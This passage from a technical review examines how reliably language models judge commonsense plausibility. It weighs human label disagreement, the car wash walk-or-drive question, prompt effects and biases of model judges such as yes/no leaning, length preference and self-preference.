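| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

People rated "proud" the most plausible of the three answers, but the official answer was one of the other two, so a model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

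With only five ratings, some of the mismatches are probably due to chance. A single rating of 2 accounts for nearly all of the gap between "relieved" and "proud". However, Palta and colleagues read the mismatched questions and found that these more often had real faults, such as ambiguity or answers that did not fit the question.

The statements in the SemEval-2020 competition, such as the one about the elephant in the fridge, also had only one official label each. In *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset*, Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) describe collecting new labels for these statements from many crowd workers. They argue that plausibility is subjective, so labels should record more than "plausible" or "implausible", and that several people should label each statement to make sure the labels are valid.

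Graded labels need several raters to be useful. If the average rating of a statement is 3 out of 5, everybody may think it moderately plausible, or half may think it obvious and half absurd. Only the individual ratings show which is the case.

### Statements with more than one defensible label

People can also choose one label when they would have accepted the other. For example, someone who has to answer yes or no to "People open a window when they feel hot" may think both answers are reasonable and pick one.

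*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how the lack of a single right answer affects the choice of a judge. It distinguishes a forced choice, where a rater has to pick one label, from a response set, where the rater marks every label that seems reasonable. If the options are "yes" and "no", a rater can hold three positions: only yes, only no, or either. A forced choice has no way to record "either", and the researchers prove that nobody can work it out from the forced choices alone, even if raters never make mistakes.

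An invented example shows how this can make the worse of two judges look better. Of 100 statements, 70 are clearly acceptable, 10 are clearly unacceptable and 20 could go either way. When people have to choose, they say "yes" to all 20 unclear statements. Judge A labels every clear statement correctly and says "no" to the unclear ones. Judge B is lenient, so it accepts 8 of the 10 unacceptable statements and says "yes" to the unclear ones.

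| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 80 clear statements | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 80% | 92% |
| Labels that people would consider reasonable | 100% | 92% |

A researcher who has only the forced choices would pick judge B, which misses most of the absurd statements.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same effect in real data, using five models to judge whether online comments were toxic. Human raters had already labelled the comments, but the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one label. Nobody had asked how many of the people behind that label would also have considered "toxic" reasonable. The researchers therefore tried several assumptions. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would have considered that label reasonable, and measured how often each judge made the same decision:

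| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual method compares a judge with the most common human label, and it selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 under every assumption. But if the share is 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 does about a third worse than Mistral Small. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can depend on this share, which ordinary labels don't record. Because the true share is unknown, the experiment doesn't establish which judge is better.

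The researchers address this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with that option was as good for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### Where people do agree

The case against a right answer is weaker for the statements that plausibility researchers usually study. Raters classed 2,805 of the 4,407 statements in the large survey as opinions. *VERA* requires a commonsense statement to be objectively correct or incorrect, so its definition would exclude these. People agreed more about the facts, whose commonsensicality was 9.4 points higher on average. Nearly all the models also scored better on facts alone.

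Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, give figures for a task much closer to a judge's. They took 2,000 statements from the SemEval-2020 pairs and showed them to crowd workers one at a time. Five people labelled each statement as plausible or implausible. The researchers then tested ChatGPT on 100 statements from each level of agreement, with the majority label as the standard:

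| Votes of the five people | Statements | Share | ChatGPT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1,249 | 62% | 95% |
| Four against one | 497 | 25% | 90% |
| Three against two | 254 | 13% | 70% |

Most of these statements, then, have a right answer. If the samples were typical, ChatGPT was right on about 91% of all the statements, and about 40% of its errors were on the 13% of statements where the vote was three to two.

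Many of those errors may not be real. If 60% of a population accepts a statement, a majority of a group of five will reject it about 32% of the time, so a second group could reverse the label. With the competition's official labels instead, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on the closely split statements and stayed at 95% on the unanimous ones.

People's average ratings can also be very reliable. In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, a study of how people process sentences, about 31 people rated the plausibility of each sentence from 1 to 7. When the researchers split the raters in half at random, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.91.

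People may agree less about the output of a modern language model. The sentences in that study deliberately ranged from completely plausible to nonsensical, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. The SemEval pairs were also unusually clear. A unanimous vote of five doesn't mean that everybody agrees either, since a statement that 90% of people accept will get all five votes 59% of the time.

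Agreement was lower in *NovaCOMET* (2023), where crowd workers judged the plausibility of everyday inferences, most of them written by language models. On 200 examples with three labels each, kappa was 0.32. On the SemEval statements, two people chosen at random would agree about 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.65 if half the statements are plausible. Part of the difference may be because kappa tends to be low when most items are acceptable.

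Eichel and Schulte im Walde collected 15,571 ratings of 1,733 events and found that people leaned towards "plausible" and disagreed more about the implausible events. If that holds for other text, the least certain labels are the ones used to calculate the judge's false acceptance rate, f, which is already hard to estimate from a small sample.

### Choosing a standard and reporting it

Researchers can still define a usable standard, but they have to choose one, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a model writes a large number of statements and 75% of people would accept each of them. The true rate then depends on how the researcher combines the labels:

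| Rule for accepting a statement | True rate |
|---|---|
| One person accepts it | 75% |
| Most of three people accept it | 84% |
| Most of five people accept it | 90% |
| Most of the population accepts it | 100% |

The first rule measures the chance that a random reader will accept a random statement, which is 75% here. The last rule measures the share of statements that most readers accept, which is 100%. Both figures are correct, but a judge that accepted everything would be 25 points too generous by the first rule and perfect by the last. A researcher who collects one label per statement is estimating the first figure.

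The result also depends on who does the labelling. Kejriwal and colleagues had six students and researchers label the same true-or-false statements about situations such as camping and a dental appointment. The standard deviation of the six people's acceptance rates was between 2 and 5 points across the four situations. Having one person label more statements would not remove the differences between people, and the usual margin of error doesn't include them. Dividing the statements among several people is better.

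Who is surveyed matters even more for some statements. The 2,046 people in the large survey included about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and 668 of the statements came from campaign emails. A sample with a different political mix could easily have reversed the majority view on some of these, but would be unlikely to change it on whether a ball is round. A paper should therefore report where its labellers came from, and should not present their majority view as what "people" think without that detail.

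The question "Does this agree with your common sense?" doesn't specify whether a judge should give its own view or predict other people's. The choice affects models differently. GPT-5 matched the human majority 8 points more often when it had to predict what most people would say, but GPT-3.5 did so 3 points less often. It would be clearer to ask whether most adults in a named country would accept the statement as usually true. The words "usually true" also allow for exceptions, such as people who own air conditioning.

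Human labellers and the model judge should get the same question and the same options, including one for statements that could go either way. Labellers should answer without seeing a model's reasoning, because Palta and colleagues showed that it can change what people find plausible.

A researcher can then report the share of unclear statements separately from the acceptance rate, and give the judge's error rates both for all statements and for those on which nearly all labellers agreed. If a judge accepts many statements that nearly everybody rejects, disagreement among people does not explain those errors. If its errors are mostly on statements that split the labellers evenly, a better judge would not help much, and the researcher may need a more precise question.

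## Whether models apply the commonsense they have

When a judge accepts a statement that nearly everybody rejects, it may lack the knowledge that would expose the mistake, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. A better prompt may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a better model.

### Early tests on single statements

Liu and colleagues compared Vera, their trained model with 5 billion parameters, with OpenAI's models of early 2023. They turned each benchmark question into statements, one for each possible answer, and asked whether each statement was correct. The average accuracies were:

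| Model | Benchmarks Vera trained on | Similar new benchmarks | Less similar new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 86% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 61% | 63% |

Liu and colleagues warn that these figures may underestimate ChatGPT and GPT-4, because the researchers had no access to those models' token probabilities. With Vera and GPT-3.5, they could pick the statement with the highest score. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave only "yes" or "no", so when either model accepted both the right answer and a wrong one, the researchers broke the tie at random.

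The underestimate is probably large, since most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. On the four true-or-false datasets, where ties cannot occur, the chat models did much better:

| Dataset | Vera | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 69% | 72% | 81% |
| Spatial Commonsense | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| StrategyQA | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| CREAK | 85% | 91% | 91% |

GPT-4 beat Vera on all four datasets and ChatGPT beat it on three, although GPT-4's scores seem to come from only about 100 items per dataset. True-or-false questions are also closer to what a commonsense judge does. Vera scored 98% on the SemEval pairs, which were among its training benchmarks. LLaMA3-70B later scored about the same without special training.

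Liu and colleagues also collected 27 commonsense mistakes that people had reported from ChatGPT, and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera rejected 20 of the mistakes and 2 of the corrections, which gives a correct acceptance rate, s, of 0.93 and a false acceptance rate, f, of 0.26. In one mistake, ChatGPT wrote that a marble would sink in mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. The sentence includes the fact needed to get the answer right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

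### The car wash question

The best-known example of this kind of failure is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

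The models probably have the knowledge that washing a car requires the car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car-wash question with a distance of 100 metres, and it recommended walking 20 times out of 20. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected its answer 19 times. The follow-up question hints strongly at the answer but contains no new facts.

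Li and colleagues tested what determines the answer by changing the distance. They used seven models whose token probabilities are available, and calculated a score for each question:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The researchers placed the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, then did the same with a coffee shop, which people can sensibly walk to if it is close. If the need for the car determined the score, the car wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change.

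Instead, the car wash score fell with distance in nearly the same way as the coffee shop score, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. It was lower by a roughly constant amount, so the need for the car did shift the models towards driving. But for six of the seven models, the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. They favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

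The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. So a model can get the car wash question right without being any better at taking the car into account.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

To separate models that take a requirement into account from models that are merely cautious, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. A small change removes the requirement, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Ten models answered both versions seven times. The table shows how often four of them chose the cautious option, such as driving:

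| | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The difference plays the same role as a judge's discrimination, s − f. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% in the first column but have a difference of zero. The figures for people are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

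The best models come close to people on this test but still struggle with questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination. When the cautious option was necessary, the ten models chose it 73% of the time on these questions and at least 92% of the time on every other type. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

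### How much the prompt matters

Jo tried six prompts on the 100-metre car wash question, 20 times each. Some prompts used STAR, a method for answering interview questions, and had the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Instructions given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
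| Adviser, with STAR | 85% |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, with further background | 100% |

Stating the facts, including that the car was in the driveway at home, helped less than making the model write down the task before it answered. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in its 17 correct answers and as getting the person there in its three wrong ones.

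In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same short STAR prompt, and it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the STAR instructions inside two versions of a 60-line prompt from a commercial interview coach, and accuracy fell to 0% and 30%. The long prompt had instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have made the model answer before it reasoned. One response began by recommending walking, then went through the STAR steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there. But the long prompt differed in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

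Jo's studies also used only one question, whose right answer was to drive, so a prompt that made the model favour driving in general would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three prompts on four models with their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement. DeepSeek R1 gained 4 points when it had to break the goal into steps or resources. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. It made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious option 31 points more often when caution was unnecessary, but barely changed how often it did so when caution was needed.

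### Noticing a problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests for similar failures on a larger scale. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work. In one, the user received a failing exam result the day before yesterday and plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise that score. In others, the user plans to carry sand in an open funnel or pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens. Each request contains about six numbers, such as prices and distances, that could lead the model to start calculating.

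A response passed only if it identified the problem and declined to carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%.

These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept requests because models had failed on them, and rewrote those whose problem was too easy to spot. Some requests also depend on knowledge that many adults lack, such as how a compass behaves in a strong electromagnetic field. The benchmark has no matching requests without a flaw, so a model that objected to everything could do well. A language model also graded the responses.

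Newer models may score higher. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate was about 10 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and GPT-5.5's was about 4 points higher than GPT-5.4's.

In many failures, the model noticed the problem but went ahead with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked again in three ways. They added a hint that the plan might be impossible and told the model to check first, or they revealed that the request contained an impossible premise, or they removed the request and asked only about a one-sentence statement of the problem. The table shows how many of the former failures became passes:

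| Model | Hint | Problem revealed | Statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2 | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the details of the request suppress it. The results support this for the cases they asked about again, but that is not very surprising, since the models had already noticed the problem once in those cases.

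The experiment leaves out the responses that never mentioned the problem. These made up 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, compared with 13% in which it noticed the problem and went ahead. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 60% and 16%. Some of the failures to mention the problem could come from a real lack of knowledge, and asking about those cases again would have been a stronger test.

### Knowledge of degrees of plausibility

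The car wash and SaliTrap questions have clear answers, but many statements are only somewhat implausible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for information about differences in plausibility. They used four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday).

A model represents each sentence it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted one sentence's numbers from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a direction in the model's internal space, and a new sentence's position along it indicates the sentence's category. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method separated the categories as well as sentence probability did, or better. The difficulty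 that *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* found in telling possible from impossible events may therefore be partly due to measuring plausibility by sentence probability.

Lepori and colleagues also used the positions to predict how people would divide over whether an event was possible. These are some of their examples, with predictions from Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal positions | Predicted from sentence probability |
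|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Positions along the direction from improbable to probable also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely events were. The models were fairly small (at most 13 billion parameters), and the study didn't test their answers to questions about plausibility. Information that researchers can extract from a model may have little effect on its answers, although Lepori and colleagues give preliminary evidence that shifting a model's activations along these directions changes the text it writes.

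Direct questions about degrees of plausibility are still difficult, even for much larger models, as Baghel and colleagues found with their soccer-ball scenes.

*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested whether plausibility affects how models interpret ambiguous Turkish sentences. One sentence can mean that a fashion model ran away from reporters or that the fashion model's bodyguard did, and the first reading is more plausible. Other sentences had the same structure, but the opposite reading was more plausible. This change in plausibility shifted the choices of 86 Turkish speakers by 38.9 percentage points in the expected direction. For three language models, the shifts were 0, +10 and −20 points.

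The experiment is too small to establish how sensitive the models are. Karakaş tested two models on 40 sentences and a third on 20. The margin of error on the 10-point shift is about 31 points, so the model with that shift could be as sensitive as people. Karakaş didn't test the strongest models, and compared the probabilities of two continuations instead of asking the models to choose a reading. The results are therefore only weak evidence about how well a model judges when asked directly.

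### Single statements and longer texts

In one respect, a judge has an easier task than the models in the car wash and SaliTrap experiments. It is asked whether something makes sense, while they were asked for advice or a plan. The failure rates from those experiments therefore don't measure how often a judge would err.

They do suggest that a judge may reject a bare statement more reliably than it detects the same flaw in a long text, where it must also process other details. This is only an inference, and the SaliTrap re-asking experiment comes closest to testing it. With the hint, the model read the whole request and first had to say whether the plan was feasible, much as a judge would. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94% on the statement alone and 60% with the hint, but for each of the other three models the two results were within 3 points of each other. The requests were also short, so the experiment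 provides little evidence about full-length stories.

A direct test would give the model the same absurd sentence alone and inside an otherwise sensible story, along with unaltered stories to measure how often it flags a story wrongly. If flaws are harder to detect in longer texts, this could help explain why ChatGPT seems to have missed most of the unacceptable texts in the story study.

A judge that checks each sentence separately would miss some flaws that depend on earlier sentences. "She walked to the car wash" is sensible unless an earlier sentence says that she went to wash her car. Small errors would also add up over a story. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of good sentences, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in about 10% of good ten-sentence stories.

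The judge could also reason before it answers. A prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" prevents this, unless the model reasons separately before it writes its reply. Jo's results make this worth trying, but they come from a single question about a car wash.

Telling the judge what to look for can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly. When the instructions also described the requirement, such as needing a vehicle, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the requirement no longer applied. A researcher who adds a warning to a judge's prompt therefore needs to test the prompt on acceptable statements as well as absurd ones.

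## Whether the judge errs equally on what it compares

A comparison can be trusted only if the judge accepts the same share of good statements (s) in each group and the same share of bad ones (f) in each group (the equal-error condition). A bias therefore matters only when it affects one group more than the other. Most evidence on these biases comes from judges that assess exam answers, legal texts or chatbot replies, and little comes from commonsense labels.

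### A lean towards yes or no

*Say What You Mean!* (2023) found that language models often failed to write valid sentences about negative facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. A model might write "Lions live in the ocean", yet correctly answer "no" when asked whether they do. The study attributes this partly to the training text, in which people rarely mention such facts. The models made these errors when writing sentences, so the finding is not evidence that a model used as a judge leans towards "yes".

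Later work on yes-or-no questions found the opposite lean. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five models in several wordings. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void". In another, it answered yes or no to "Is this clause valid?" On the English questions, which were all about legal texts, GPT-4o picked the second option 37% of the time in the neutral wording but answered "no" 63% of the time in the yes-or-no wording. All five models shifted toward "no" in English, but there was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

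Braun's published counts suggest that models lean towards rejecting a claim, even when that means answering "yes". Braun concludes instead that they favour the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" also seemed too common when the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" But a "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, so it should be compared with how often the model chose "valid" in the neutral wording. GPT-4o chose "valid", the first option, 2,129 times in the neutral wording, but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times. The other four models show the same drop. The drop could also have arisen because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, which would have inflated the neutral count.

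Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that language models differ in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". They asked 29 models whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" means that Savir might be there. The models mostly had to answer without reasoning first. Fifteen were more accurate when the right answer was "yes" and 14 when it was "no". Some small models gave nearly the same answer to everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes" and Claude Opus 4.7 moderately towards "no".

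These two studies concern law and logic, so the story study, in which ChatGPT graded stories and rules, provides more direct evidence. ChatGPT accepted about 97% of the texts and seems to have missed most of the bad ones. This looks like a lean towards "yes", but failing to notice the flaws would produce the same figures. Researchers therefore can't assume which way a judge leans and have to measure it for the one they use.

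A judge's bias cancels out in a comparison if it is the same for every statement, but it can vary from statement to statement, and negation is one likely reason. In an invented example, one group of statements has no negations and the other has a negation in every statement. In each group, 90% of the statements are acceptable, and the judge accepts half of the unacceptable ones. It accepts 98% of the acceptable statements without a negation, such as "People keep milk in the fridge", but only 88% of the acceptable statements with one, such as "People don't keep milk in the oven".

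| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements with a negation | 10% | 40% |
| True rate, p | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate, q | 92.3% | 89.6% |

Group A gets a false lead of 2.7 points, which is larger than the 1.9-point lead of stories over rules in the judge's labels. Rules could easily contain more negations than stories, since warnings about what not to do are a natural kind of rule. Bian and colleagues did not report the number of negations.

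It is uncertain how much negation affects a commonsense judge. Hasan and colleagues found very large effects, but they negated the question, not the statement being judged. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of questions that began with phrases like "Is it incorrect that" and to 66% of the same questions with "Is it not correct that", although the right answers were identical. Some of this difference comes from ambiguity, because the second wording can sound like a request for agreement. A commonsense study asks the same question about every statement, so an effect of the question's wording would cancel when the two groups are compared. A researcher can check whether negated statements cause a problem by repeating the comparison without them.

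The bias can also depend on the model's knowledge. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted factual questions by whether each of four models had correct, incorrect or no knowledge of the answer. They asked every question in two forms, one with a yes-or-no answer and one with a choice between two full statements. The models favoured "no" more in the yes-or-no form, and the difference was largest on questions where they had no knowledge of the answer. An "I don't know" option generally reduced the difference, while reasoning step by step tended to increase it, so letting a judge reason before it answers could strengthen the bias.

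If the same holds for common sense, a judge will reject good statements more often when the subject is unfamiliar. A set of statements about farming could then score lower than an equally good set about office life because the judge is less accurate on farming. The story study avoided this by using the same questions for both formats.

### Odd events and false generalisations

A rule makes a general claim, but a story can report an odd event, such as gluing a decoration onto a cake, without being false. If stories contain fewer false claims for this reason, they should score higher. But the comparison is skewed if the judge misses a larger share of the errors in one format than in the other.

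The judge may falsely accept stories more often than rules, which would make f higher for stories. A judge that assesses only whether the event could have happened will accept the cake story. People who consider whether anybody would sensibly do it will reject the story, so the judge's answer counts as a false acceptance. The corresponding rule is easier to reject because it is wrong on either reading. However, a paragraph of rules may contain one false sentence among several true ones, and a judge could miss that too.

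Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence in commonsense ratings that the kind of statement affects models and people differently. When they treated an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, as a whole population, abstract statements such as "Our greatest misfortunes come to us from ourselves" scored 5.2 points higher in commonsensicality than statements about everyday reality, such as "The last thing you do when you take a shower is dry off". This differed significantly from the human pattern. However, their score measures agreement within a population, so it gives no direct evidence about s and f.

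The story study's published figures allow a rough test of whether the judge has the same error rates on both sides of a comparison. If it does, the gap it measures is the true gap multiplied by its discrimination, s − f, so the measured gap can't be larger than the true one.

| Written by | Judge's gap between stories and rules | Authors' gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.86 points | 6 points | 0.14 |
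| Vicuna | 2.61 points | 2 points | 1.3 |
| Alpaca | 2.14 points | 10 points | 0.21 |

Vicuna's ratio is above 1, which equal errors alone cannot produce. But with only 50 texts in each group, the authors' gap of 2 points has a margin of error of about 10. If the judge's discrimination is about 0.3, as the study's overall figures suggest, equal errors would require a true gap of 8.7 points for Vicuna, which is within that margin. The two gaps also come from different samples, since the authors' texts were all from CommonsenseQA. The ratio is a reason to doubt the equal-error condition, but it doesn't show that the judge violated it.

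The same figures give an estimate of f for each group, assuming that every text the judge rejected really was bad. The share of bad texts it caught is then its rejection rate divided by the share of texts that were bad. The judge rejected 1.18% of Vicuna's stories, and the authors found 6% of their own sample to be bad. On that assumption, the judge caught about a fifth of the bad stories and accepted the rest.

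| Written by | Estimated f, stories | Estimated f, rules | Bad stories and rules in the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 2 and 5 |
| Vicuna | 0.80 | 0.53 | 3 and 4 |
| Alpaca | 0.62 | 0.69 | 6 and 11 |
| All three | 0.71 | 0.70 | 11 and 20 |

Taken together, the three models give almost the same f for stories and rules, as the study's comparison requires. But this is weak support, because the estimates rest on 31 bad texts. Even if CommonsenseQA is typical of the other datasets, the 95% interval for f is about 0.49 to 0.83 for stories and 0.55 to 0.80 for rules, so the judge could be much more lenient with either format than with the other.

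A firm test would take far more labels. People would need to find about 120 bad texts in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an f of 0.70 and one of 0.85. If one text in ten is bad, they would have to read about 1,200 in each format. It would take less work to write the errors on purpose, stating each absurd idea once as a rule and once as an event in a story, and count how many of each the judge catches. But invented errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make by themselves.

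### Length

Judges of chatbot replies often favour longer ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding to replies that judges compared in pairs. The measured bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. A better judge therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A judge that labels one statement at a time, rather than comparing two, may respond to length differently.

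Length bias cancels out of a comparison only when the groups of texts being compared are about equally long. In the story study, each of the three models wrote stories that were about a quarter longer than its rules. Lengths differed more between models, with ChatGPT's stories averaging 83 words and Alpaca's 50, not counting common words such as "the". Length bias could therefore distort a ranking of the models more than the comparison of stories with rules.

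Across the six groups of texts, average length had a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's acceptance rate and 0.79 with the authors' own acceptance rate. The judge may favor longer texts, or the model that wrote the longest texts may have been the best one. Comparing stories and rules of similar length would separate these explanations better, and it requires no new labels.

### Self-preference and shared mistakes

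Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by models of the same family. It is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measure, the difference between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives others, mixes bias with real quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) compared judges' preferences with objectively correct answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Judges still showed a harmful bias on questions they had answered wrongly, and stronger models were more prone to it when they were wrong.

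Even that may not be a preference for the model's own text. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) note that a judge is likely to misjudge a question it can't answer, whether or not one of the answers is its own. They estimate that allowing for this could remove 89.6% of the error in measurements of self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to follow instructions with objectively checkable requirements, and found little or no self-preference. None of these four studies is about commonsense plausibility, where objective checks are rarely available.

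When a judge compares models, whether it shares a writer's mistakes matters more than whether it recognises its own writing. A model that has wrongly learned that people use glue sticks on cakes may write a story in which someone does this and, as a judge, accept the same story. It will also accept the story from any other model that has learned the same thing. Its f is then higher for models that make the same mistakes as it does, and hiding the writer's name doesn't prevent this.

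*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

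The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low, because the judge marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered wrongly itself. The same mechanism applies to a commonsense judge, though the effect may be weaker because that judge doesn't compare each statement with an answer of its own.

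Self-preference is a bigger problem for ranking models than for comparing two formats from one model. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of good statements (s = 0.99) from either model, but accepts 85% of its own bad statements and only 70% of the other model's. If both models have a true rate of 90%, the judge accepts 97.6% of its own statements and 96.1% of the other model's. The other model would need a true rate of about 95% to match the judge's score for itself.

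Suppose the same judge compares its own stories with its own rules, with true rates of 93% and 87%. It is lenient towards both, so stories still come out ahead, but their lead shrinks from 6 points to 0.8 (0.14 × 6). With the less lenient rates, the lead would have been 1.7 points. A researcher could miss a real difference between the formats but would not get their order wrong. This does not hold if the judge favours its own stories more than its own rules.

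The estimates of f from the story study fit this pattern. For stories and rules combined, the ChatGPT judge accepted about 86% of ChatGPT's bad texts, 65% of Vicuna's and 67% of Alpaca's. Only seven of the 100 ChatGPT texts in the human sample were bad, so chance could explain the difference. ChatGPT's errors may also have been subtler. Vicuna is also related to ChatGPT, because its developers trained it on about 125,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

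### Five judges and 4,000 votes

In the November 2026 study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judges compared chatbot replies that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. The study also measured how much a ranking of AI systems depends on the judge. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. It examined general judging, not commonsense labels.

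The researchers expected judges to disagree with people about single comparisons but to rank the nine systems in much the same way. The judges did disagree on single comparisons, with a median kappa of 0.22, but their rankings also differed from people's more than expected. The median rank correlation was 0.67, below the researchers' threshold of 0.8. Nine systems form 36 pairs, of which a judge reverses two at a correlation of 0.89, six at 0.67 and 15 at 0.17.

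| Judge | Kappa with voters | Rank correlation with voters | Lean towards its own company's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | +19 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +13 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +17 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | −4 points |

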